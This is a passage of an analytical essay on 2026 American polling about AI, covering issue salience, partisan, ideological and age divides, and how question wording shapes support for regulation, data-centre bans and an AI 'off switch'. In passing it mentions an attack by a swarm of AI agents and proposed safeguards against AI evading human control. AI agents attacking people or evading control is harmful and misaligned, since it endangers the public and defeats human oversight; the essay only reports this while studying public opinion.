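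The most recent figure is much higher, at 35%. That is the share of 1,119 adults who included AI among the most important issues in their vote when AP-NORC polled them from 8 to 12 October, EconoTimes reports. But 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. People could clearly name several issues, so the result is closer to a rating of importance than to a ranking. It therefore doesn't show that AI rose from 6% to 35% over the summer.

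### Why so few people who fear AI put it first

One explanation is that people don't quite believe their own answers. Some may never have considered extinction by AI before a pollster asked about it, and choosing "likely" has no consequences for them. The 17% who chose "almost certain" in Politico's poll are hard to take literally, since that would mean about one adult in six lives with the near-certainty of a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities was concerned that it might be collecting "pseudo-opinions". It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives and that fewer than 10% worried a lot, which is less worry than YouGov's result would suggest.

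People who gave extinction within fifty years a higher chance were also more likely to support a pause in AI research, which would not happen if they had answered at random. A general dislike of AI could produce both answers, though. Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were shading their answers to make a good impression. It asked them how many other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, because people who hide an embarrassing opinion may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% held the view themselves. If people misreported their fear, they probably understated it, but they may simply have guessed badly about other Americans.

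Feeling helpless could also keep AI off people's lists. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune, expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job and mentioned the film *Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. People also have no obvious way to act on such a worry by voting. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, and in the AP-NORC poll few people thought either party would handle AI better.

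This may explain why AI matters little when people choose a candidate. It explains their answers to Gallup less convincingly, because Gallup asked about the country's problems, not their vote. Many respondents named inflation or poor leadership, and an ordinary person can do little about those either. Researchers could test the explanation better by asking people whether they or their government can do anything about AI, then comparing the priorities of those who say yes with those who say no.

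Competition from other issues is a better-supported explanation. Inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years, and in early October YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) recorded the highest share yet naming it as their top issue. The economy, health care and the war with Iran led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), Gallup's last report on voters' priorities before the election. When prices are high and the country is at war, a question that asks for only the top two issues leaves little room for anything else. AI did better when people could name several issues, which fits this explanation.

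Competition from other problems can't fully explain why so few people name AI, because Gallup's July question allowed more than one answer. The answers added up to 133%, so many people named more than one problem, but hardly any of them named AI. Some people who expect AI to take their work might have answered "jobs" instead, but only 1% mentioned unemployment or jobs at all. People seem rarely to think of AI until a pollster brings it up.

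This may be because the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, as Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument think. Polls on jobs support their view. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). More people now fear for their own jobs, though. The 30% was up from 21% a year earlier, and Gallup found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026).

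In Rethink Priorities' study, 22% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within fifty years, but only 9% thought so for the next ten, so more than half of the first group apparently placed the danger at least a decade away. Everyday worry about AI was also more closely linked to the belief that AI would do net harm than to the belief that it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests this is because people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, but adds that the broad question about harm may have captured many fears at once.

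People react more strongly to AI once it has arrived near them. Voters polled by The Argument opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults would oppose an AI data centre in their own community. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Physical distance can't be what matters most, because the war is thousands of miles from most Americans. But it was already happening, unlike extinction from AI, which was still a forecast.

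If distance is the main obstacle, AI's rank could change quickly. Jain draws a comparison with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the Supreme Court had done it. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would have the same effect for AI. The kind of crisis would matter for a species-level appeal, since people would direct much of their anger over mass layoffs at employers, whereas an attack by AI agents would look more like a conflict between humans and machines. The attack by a swarm of agents that Amodei cited in September was evidently too small or too remote to have that effect. A month later, AI was still 29 points behind the war with Iran in AP-NORC's list of voting issues.

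## How party, ideology and age divide opinion on AI

Few voters rank AI as a high priority, but American opinion on it has begun to divide by party. One of the widest gaps is over how serious the danger is. This is a problem for species-level framing, because an appeal to a shared threat works best when both sides already see one.

### Liberals grow more afraid

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell one point among conservatives, so conservatives went from being 3 points more likely than liberals to be concerned to being 17 points less likely.

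The swing between the 2023 and 2026 polls is probably too large to be due to chance. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 Americans about extinction in June 2025. If the 2023 and 2026 polls each included about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, sampling error alone could move the gap between the two groups by about 11 points.

The timing of the split between the parties is harder to establish. Among all Americans, concern about extinction fell from 46% in spring 2023 to 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% by June 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) still found almost no difference between the parties in October 2025. In its survey of 2,519 people, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans put the risk to society in the top two of five categories. Early in 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some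 technology would end the human race, though the question did not mention AI. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious.

These figures suggest that most of the gap opened in 2026, but the questions differ too much to be sure. In Politico's poll from the same month, Harris's and Trump's voters were only 10 points apart on whether there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Republicans and Democrats may disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists.

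Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to a survey led by researchers at Rutgers University. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had that confidence. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that by August 2026 the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. The gap between the parties reversed but stayed about the same size, at 11 points in 2024 and 12 in 2026. Overall confidence hardly changed and stood at 46%. The latest wave surveyed 5,154 people, but the sample was opt-in.

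Pew's surveys show the same sequence. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026).

### Closer on regulation, depending on the question

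The parties were only 5 points apart on regulation in the Rutgers survey, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting AI strictly regulated because of its risks. Since 56% of Republicans also had confidence in AI, at least 13% of them must have held both views, much as many people think well of aircraft and still want the government to regulate them.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel, found that Democrats and Republicans differed more over regulation than over AI's expected impact. In June and July 2026, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, while 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

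The wording may explain much of this. Rutgers asked what the rules should be, whereas Annenberg asked respondents to judge what "the government" had done, which in 2026 meant a Republican administration. A Republican who wants strict rules can still believe that Trump has the issue under control. In the Annenberg survey, 31% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats.

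| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| Same question | September 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | +17 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | Late 2024 | 56% | 45% | +11 |
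| Same question | August 2026 | 44% | 56% | −12 |
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers) | August 2026 | 62% | 57% | +5 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 |

On both regulation questions, most supporters of each party wanted more control over AI than they thought they had, or at least strict control. This agreement is a better basis for a coalition than fear of AI, because two groups can support the same rule while disagreeing about how bad things would get without it.

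Voters also do not clearly prefer either party on AI. When NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, 20% thought Republicans would deal better with AI and 19% chose Democrats. Another 24% thought the parties were about the same, and 33% thought neither would do a good job. The share choosing neither was almost twice as high as for any other issue in the poll. On health care, for example, Democrats led by 20 points and only 17% chose neither.

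A month and a half later, Fox News (2026) reported that 51% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Those answers total 97%, so the pollsters apparently pushed people who trusted neither party to choose one. The poll also found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Party supporters had therefore started to disagree about AI before many of them thought their own party handled it better.

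### Why the parties changed places

The simplest explanation is the change of president. People tend to trust an institution more when their own party runs it, and when asked whether AI will serve the public, they may think about who will supervise it. In YouGov's survey on technology, 50% of Republicans trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, compared with 29% of Democrats. The timing also fits, since Republicans were the warier party under Joe Biden and Democrats became so under Trump.

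However, conservatives' fear of extinction was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though Trump had taken office in between. The explanation could still be right. Suppose news about AI raised fear by *g* points in both groups, while Trump's return added *e* points among liberals and removed *e* points among conservatives. Liberals' fear rose by 19 points and conservatives' fell by 1, so *g* + *e* = 19 and *g* − *e* = −1, which gives *g* = 9 and *e* = 10. On this account, the news did alarm conservatives, but having a Republican president reassured them by about as much. However, the four percentages are equally consistent with conservatives ignoring both the news and the president, and liberals becoming alarmed for reasons that applied only to them.

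YouGov and Rutgers cannot settle this because they ran repeated cross-sections, surveys that question a new sample each time. These show how a group's average has changed, but not which individuals changed or why. People may also move between groups. If moderates who already feared AI began to call themselves liberals, average concern among liberals could rise without anyone changing their mind about AI.

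Trump's statements may also have served as partisan cues, but they were mixed in autumn 2026. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

Neither remark can have caused the reversal in the Rutgers survey, which ended on 1 August. The "hoax" remark came four days before YouGov began the poll in which only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, so it may have lowered that figure. To find out, researchers would need a comparable figure from just before 14 September. Better still, they could randomly assign Republicans to see the "hoax" remark, the remark about guardrails, or neither. If those who saw the "hoax" remark then worried less than those who saw the one about guardrails,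 Trump's words would be the likely reason.

Trump had embraced the industry well before the autumn, and as he did, Republicans and Democrats grew further apart in their opinions of several AI companies. In May 2026, Axios (2026) published its yearly poll on the reputations of well-known companies. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point. Earlier in the year, it had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

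Cue theory would predict Anthropic's case if Republicans come to like the companies that Trump favours. But Democrats may equally have come to like Anthropic because it stood up to him, and one company provides little evidence.

Dislike of technology executives might also have turned Democrats against AI. John Gerzema, whose firm ran the reputation poll, described a cultural divide over whether AI is "a benefactor or a 'broligarchy'", meaning rule by rich men from the technology industry. But distrust of executives is not confined to Democrats. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies. Republicans and people who lean towards them made up 42% of NBC's sample. If they make up a similar share of the public, nearly four in ten of them would have to distrust those leaders to reach 74%, even if every other American did.

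Use of AI is a weaker explanation for the party divide, because Democrats and Republicans use it almost equally. In Annenberg's June and July survey, about a third of each party had used AI many times or nearly every day in the past month, and about a fifth had not used it at all. Frequent users do think better of AI. Of the people who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

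The ideological extremes differ somewhat more in their use of AI. YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal people and 28% of very conservative people used it regularly. Even if regular use lowered pessimism by the 25 points that separate Annenberg's heavy users from its non-users, this 10-point difference in use would produce a gap in pessimism of only 2.5 points. Regular use probably lowers pessimism by less than 25 points, because people who dislike AI avoid it. Frequent users are also not always less worried. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of them were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used AI.

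The parties' existing disagreements also shape their views of AI. In Annenberg's survey, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who expected AI to do harm was 21 points for the environment and 16 for jobs, but only 9 each for privacy and children's safety online, where large majorities of both parties expected harm. In both parties, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research. A campaign about AI's electricity use is therefore likely to divide people by party, while one about children's safety is not, at least for now.

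### What happened when the same people answered twice

Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people twice, first in February and March 2026 and then in June and July. This gives its survey an advantage over the others, because researchers can see whether individuals changed their answers, and any shift in the results is much less likely to come from a change in the make-up of the sample.

Over those months both parties moved in the same direction. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Among people interviewed twice, opposition rose by an average of 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22 on whether government had done too little to regulate AI, and from 7 to 5 on whether AI would harm the country. Changes that small could be chance, but they give no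 sign that the parties were moving apart.

This does not contradict the Rutgers result. The Annenberg panel began more than a year after Trump returned to office, so it missed the period when the change of president would have had the most effect. It also ended before AI companies issued their warnings in September, and Annenberg did not ask about extinction, the topic on which YouGov found that the views of liberals and conservatives had changed most.

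### Young and old

Polls disagree about which generation is more hostile to AI. In NBC's March poll, young voters were far more negative than older ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports net ratings (the percentage with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one) of −44 among men aged 18 to 34, −41 among women of the same age and +2 among men over 50. But three months later, Pew found the most concern among people aged 65 and over, 59% of whom were more concerned than excited, compared with 55% of adults under 30 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

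The age gap in concern about AI has narrowed since 2024 because young people's opinions have changed quickly. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 and 43% of those 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2024, those shares had risen to 39% and 59%. The older group's share is still 59%, but the younger group's rose 16 points in two years, to 55%. With 4 points between them, McClain and Park describe the two groups as level.

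The polls also measure different feelings. People can be concerned about AI and still expect it to do as much good as harm, as many older people seem to. In Annenberg's summer survey, 30% of people aged 65 and over expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Another 37% of the older group expected good and bad in equal measure. When asked about AI's impact rather than their feelings about it, young people in this probability panel were more pessimistic than older people, which matches NBC's finding.

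NBC's comparison is starker than most because its oldest group consists only of men, and women tend to be warier of AI. Eom and colleagues found that 51% of women and 45% of men saw a high risk to society. In the same survey, perceived risk fell with age, from 57% of people aged 18 to 25 to 44% of those 65 and over.

Some polls from the previous winter found young people more favourable. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, gives younger women a net rating of −2 and women over 55 a rating of −9. Opinion can hardly have fallen by 39 points in three months. Navigator seems to have counted everyone under 55 as younger, which would mix people in their twenties with people in their forties and fifties. In February, YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were more likely to trust AI. That trust may come from familiarity, and someone who relies on a chatbot for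 homework can still expect AI to ruin the job market.

Work is the most obvious reason for young people's pessimism. McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people 65 and over, it reached 63%. Quinnipiac University Poll also found in March that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about jobs.

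Fear of losing a current job cannot fully explain young adults' worries about AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults under 30 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. The question would not capture a student's fear of never being hired, or other complaints that McClain and Park describe, such as the belief of many young adults that AI will make human connection and creativity harder to find.

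Axios suggests that the party gap partly reflects these anxieties, because young voters lean left. The effect is likely to be small. If people under 30 made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, the 17-point difference between Annenberg's youngest and oldest groups would make Democrats at most 1.7 points more pessimistic than Republicans. The gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction is much larger, at 17 points.

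Differences between the sexes are modest too, and may be even smaller among young people. NBC's poll had about 125 men and 125 women aged 18 to 34, so each group's net rating has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, and the 3-point difference between them is well within sampling error. A Clearer Thinking study found that women were slightly more worried about AI than men and that political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in how worried people were. The party gaps seen in 2026 may have raised that figure, but most of the disagreement about AI is probably still between people who share a party and an age group.

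## Support for AI policies and its dependence on question wording

Most Democrats and most Republicans want AI regulated, but agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice. These majorities could sustain a coalition only if people keep their view when the question offers a different alternative, when they hear the drawbacks, and when someone asks again months later.

### Standards, bans and no regulation

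The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Many of its questions were forced choices between two stated positions, though respondents could also answer "not sure".

The institute compared three policies in pairs. Under "no regulation", users alone would be responsible for illegal activity, and the makers of AI models would face no new rules. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models, for example to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or from evading human control. A ban would outlaw building systems more powerful than today's until research showed they would be safe.

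Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could therefore cite this survey to claim that three in five voters want to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a technology company to claim that only one in five do.

The answers are consistent with each other if most people like standards best and no regulation least. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 44% preferred standards to both alternatives, because the shares who chose standards over each one, 78% and 66%, add up to 144%. At most 21% can have liked the ban best, so at least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

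In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), majorities of both parties preferred a ban to no regulation, but the share was 17 points higher among Democrats (73%) than among Republicans (56%). The institute nonetheless calls partisan differences "negligible" and says that the widest gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, so chance could account for a gap of about 7 points, but hardly for 17. The parties were closer when the choice was between standards and no regulation, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards.

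The question behind the 78% also made regulation easy to support. The institute says that it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of these three pairs contains a counterargument. The standards option mentions no cost, and the no-regulation option mentions no benefit, such as faster medical research. Support was lower when the institute gave both sides' arguments. For example, 65% backed a formal safety review before release after reading that it could create red tape and slow innovation. The policies also differ, so the arguments may not explain the whole gap.

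### A data centre with and without safeguards

The institute's questions about local data centres show the effect of the alternative most clearly, because the wording of the ban stayed the same. The ban would stop companies from building new data centres in the respondent's community. Respondents preferred it by 57% to 21% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative instead required the data centres' AI systems to meet rules on safety, security and transparency, and included job protections such as retraining, respondents preferred that alternative to the ban by 47% to 38%.

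Support for the same ban fell by 19 points. Many people who chose it the first time presumably objected more to unregulated AI than to the building. The safeguards would do nothing about noise, water use or electricity bills, so people with those complaints had little reason to switch. The institute also bundled several safeguards, so it is impossible to tell whether safety rules or retraining won people over.

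The institute says it used split samples, in which different people see different versions of a question, but its published results don't give separate sample sizes for these versions. If the same people answered the versions one after another, some may have changed their answer because they noticed the difference between them.

Support for the ban fell by similar amounts in both parties, from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans. Democrats ended up evenly split, with 44% for the ban and 44% for a data centre with safeguards, while Republicans preferred the data centre by 54% to 29%.

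The institute describes these results more favourably than they warrant. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with safeguards, but those figures come from a third question in which both options allowed the data centre. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, the institute also claims "majority support" for the regulated version, although only 47% chose it over a ban.

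Other groups have also found that their preferred conditions increase support for data centres. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a Global Strategy Group memo for the clean-energy campaign Climate Power, reports that voters are receptive to local data centres that run on clean energy. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that a pledge to protect electricity customers raised net support by 22 points, and that upgrades to the power grid raised it even more. Many people evidently object to data centres for reasons that a developer could address. But separate polls with different questions cannot show which condition matters most, and an advocate who tests a favourite condition will probably find that it helps.

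Polls that offer no conditions or alternatives produce different results again. Navigator Research found in December 2025 that 36% of Americans would support a data centre in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. By the following summer, 61% opposed one and 14% supported it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Opposition did grow, as Annenberg had found 49% opposed in the spring. But Annenberg's 61% and the AI Policy Institute's 38% come from the same summer, so most of the difference must come from the questions and the samples.

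### The off switch

The AI Policy Institute found the highest support for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, a species-level appeal about human control. Overall, 86% agreed that there should be one, including 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans. The 5-point gap between the parties could be due to chance.

The institute didn't say, however, what the switch would be, who would hold it or what it would cost. It notes that researchers discuss several kinds of control, from restricting access to specialised chips to cutting off a data centre's power. Voters could have agreed whether they imagined a button inside the company or a federal official with power over every data centre.

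The institute also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, instead of having them choose between two. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, especially on subjects they haven't thought much about. One statement said that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Because it combined a factual claim with a demand, some of the 84% who agreed may have accepted only one of the two.

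On another statement, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and the parties differed by one point. This proposal is close to the ban that only 21% chose over mandatory standards, although today's systems could become more powerful without becoming smarter than humans, and "should not" is weaker than "illegal". Still, many people who agree that companies should wait evidently prefer a milder law when it is an option.

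| Proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey | Form of the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Choice against no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Required safety tests before release | Support or oppose, with both sides' arguments | 71% | 13% |
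| Mandatory standards | Choice against a ban | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Choice against no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Government tests for national-security risks | Support or oppose, with both sides' arguments | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Support or oppose, with both sides' arguments | 55% | 26% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Choice against mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

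### The same question months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its probability panel a plainer question about whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, without describing a law or presenting arguments. In February and March 2026, 65% answered "too little", according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. In June and July, 68% did. Only 8% answered "too much" in each survey. Among people who took part in both, the share answering "too little" rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1), so opinion may not have changed.

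Pollsters using other methods report similar levels of support. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, found that nearly two thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI. A week later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter safeguards. The AI Policy Institute's wording may have inflated its highest figures, but it does not explain the majority support for regulation.

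Majority support for a ban is less common. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that, when asked about AI capable of having its own experiences, 66% of the public wanted immediate regulation but only 31% agreed with a ban.

People do not have to be pessimistic about AI to want more regulation, as the Rutgers survey also suggested. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. These people may want different laws, since someone who wants labels on fake videos and someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence could both answer "too little".

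Totals can also stay steady while people change their minds in opposite directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center tested for this by correlating each person's answers in the two surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 would mean the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, almost the same as for how often people used AI (0.66), and 0.55 for local data centres. Americans seem to have real opinions about AI, though many of these opinions shift within a few months. Annenberg did not report a correlation for its question on regulation.

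### Choosing between packages of rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to find out which kind of regulation people want. In a conjoint experiment, people compare packages whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

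Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals covering AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. One pair might set an international safety rule written by firms against a national innovation rule written by the government. A single choice between these two doesn't show which feature decided it. But the computer assigned the features at random across 256,302 proposals, so safety and innovation proposals had the same mix of authors and reach. If people chose safety proposals more often overall, the aim must be the reason.

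Respondents preferred safety proposals to innovation proposals by 12.5 percentage points, choosing about 56% of the former and 44% of the latter. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Where the aims differed, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time. Proposals gained only about 3 points when governments rather than technology firms wrote the rules, and about the same when the rules were international.

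The AI Policy Institute found a larger majority for a similar choice in the United States, where 69% wanted the government to focus on safety review and 19% on AI's opportunities. Of those who took a side, 78% chose safety. Lundgren and Tallberg's average includes countries with weaker preferences. They also required undecided people to choose, and first gave everyone a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks. These differences would shrink the majority, so their 61% may be closer to how people choose when safety is only one consideration among several.

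Ideology did not predict how strongly people supported regulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, people on the left scored 0.13 points higher than people on the right after adjustment for age, education and other traits, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. Lundgren and Tallberg predicted before the experiment that people on the left would more strongly prefer rules written by governments, but found only limited support for this.

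American party loyalty may still matter despite this result. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology through three questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and combined the results from all seven countries. A Republican who dislikes big business might count as left-wing on this measure. They also finished the survey before September 2026, when YouGov recorded the wide gap between liberals and conservatives over extinction.

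The results by country give less reason to expect that AI will unite humanity. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety over innovation was also not statistically significant. Support for international rules was weakest in the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. The AI Policy Institute's American poll is consistent with this, since only 49% of Republicans supported shared safety standards after reading that China might continue without restrictions.

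### Workers against technology companies

A dispute over another American poll shows how much the results depend on the options offered. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 6,594 people chose which of two priorities should matter more to the government. One was to fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limited technology companies' profits. The other was to give the companies incentives to out-innovate the rest of the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. In March 2026, 58% chose support for workers, 20% chose incentives for companies and 22% were not sure. Trump voters favoured support for workers by 50% to 24%.

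The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in *Polling as Propaganda* that Blue Rose had offered false choices. It said the question assumes workers can gain only if companies lose, although new technology has generally raised living standards.

ITIF is right about this question. A government could retrain workers and support research at the same time, but respondents could not choose both. The options were also uneven, because one threatened company profits and the other threatened Americans' jobs. Forced choices are useful when a real decision involves a trade-off, but a fair version would give both options a drawback that might affect voters themselves, such as higher taxes or slower medical progress. The 58% result shows that people sympathise more with workers than with technology companies, but it is poor evidence of what they would give up to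 help workers.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* made the choice look even more one-sided. It reported that the public "overwhelmingly favored workers" and quoted the part of the second option about eliminating jobs, but left out the part of the first about limiting profits.

ITIF's other charges are weaker. It claimed that Blue Rose prepared respondents with emotional language about an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. But Blue Rose asked whether America was rigged in December 2025, and asked respondents to choose between workers and companies in a separate survey three months later. The line about technology being used to "stack the deck" appears in Blue Rose's commentary for readers. Blue Rose did not publish the order of the questions in the March survey, so earlier questions could still have influenced the answers.

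ITIF also accused Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, that 44% of people were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% were pessimistic. The same slide shows the more alarming result that ITIF says Blue Rose led with, and a third result that ITIF left out. In the third, only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, and 39% were pessimistic. People may well expect the technology to advance while doubting that society will benefit, so neither result alone captures public feeling.

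As ITIF says, Blue Rose has a partisan purpose. Its presentation ends with tests of which videos increase support for Democrats, and includes an advertisement claiming that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF rightly objects that this figure has no credible basis, which discredits the advertisement but not the answers people gave to other questions. ITIF also uses the critique to promote its own agenda for displaced workers, and says Blue Rose should have asked about helping them find new work. Blue Rose had asked a similar question, and 54% wanted the government to prioritise creating jobs for people displaced by AI, while 17% preferred direct payments and 15% wanted no intervention. Blue Rose does not appear to have replied publicly.

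### Polls by advocates

Advocacy groups also use forced-choice questions, as the Future of Life Institute did in *AI Principles* (2026). The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group too, and in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* it describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need". Advocacy groups can still run sound polls, but they choose which options people see and which answers to combine.

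The institute's question on preemption, in which federal law bars or overrides state laws on the same subject, is an example. Of those surveyed, 20% wanted states to set their own AI rules, 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law, and 16% would bar them from regulating. The institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the last two and conclude that 66% would accept federal law taking over. Annenberg's question on who should lead partly supports the second reading, since 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, although a third were not sure.

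The institute defends its sample by citing a 2023 test in which YouGov asked some of the same questions and got similar results. Because YouGov used identical wording, the test doesn't show whether the wording was fair. The sample may also be unrepresentative of young voters. The institute found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those 65 and over. Pew's probability panel found only a 4-point difference between the youngest and oldest adults the same month. The age bands differ slightly, and Pew did not limit its survey to likely voters, but the institute's opt-in panels may also have attracted young people who like technology.

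Responses also depend on which middle option a question offers. The institute found that 56% of voters were more concerned and 18% more excited, with 19% "totally neutral". Later that month, Pew Research Center (2026) offered "equally concerned and excited" instead, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Pew's option suits people with mixed feelings about AI better than "neutral" does, and they seem to be more common than people with no feelings about it. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) let 1,087 adults describe their feelings aloud, the largest group, at 33%, was concerned but mixed, an ambivalence that a choice between two positions hides.

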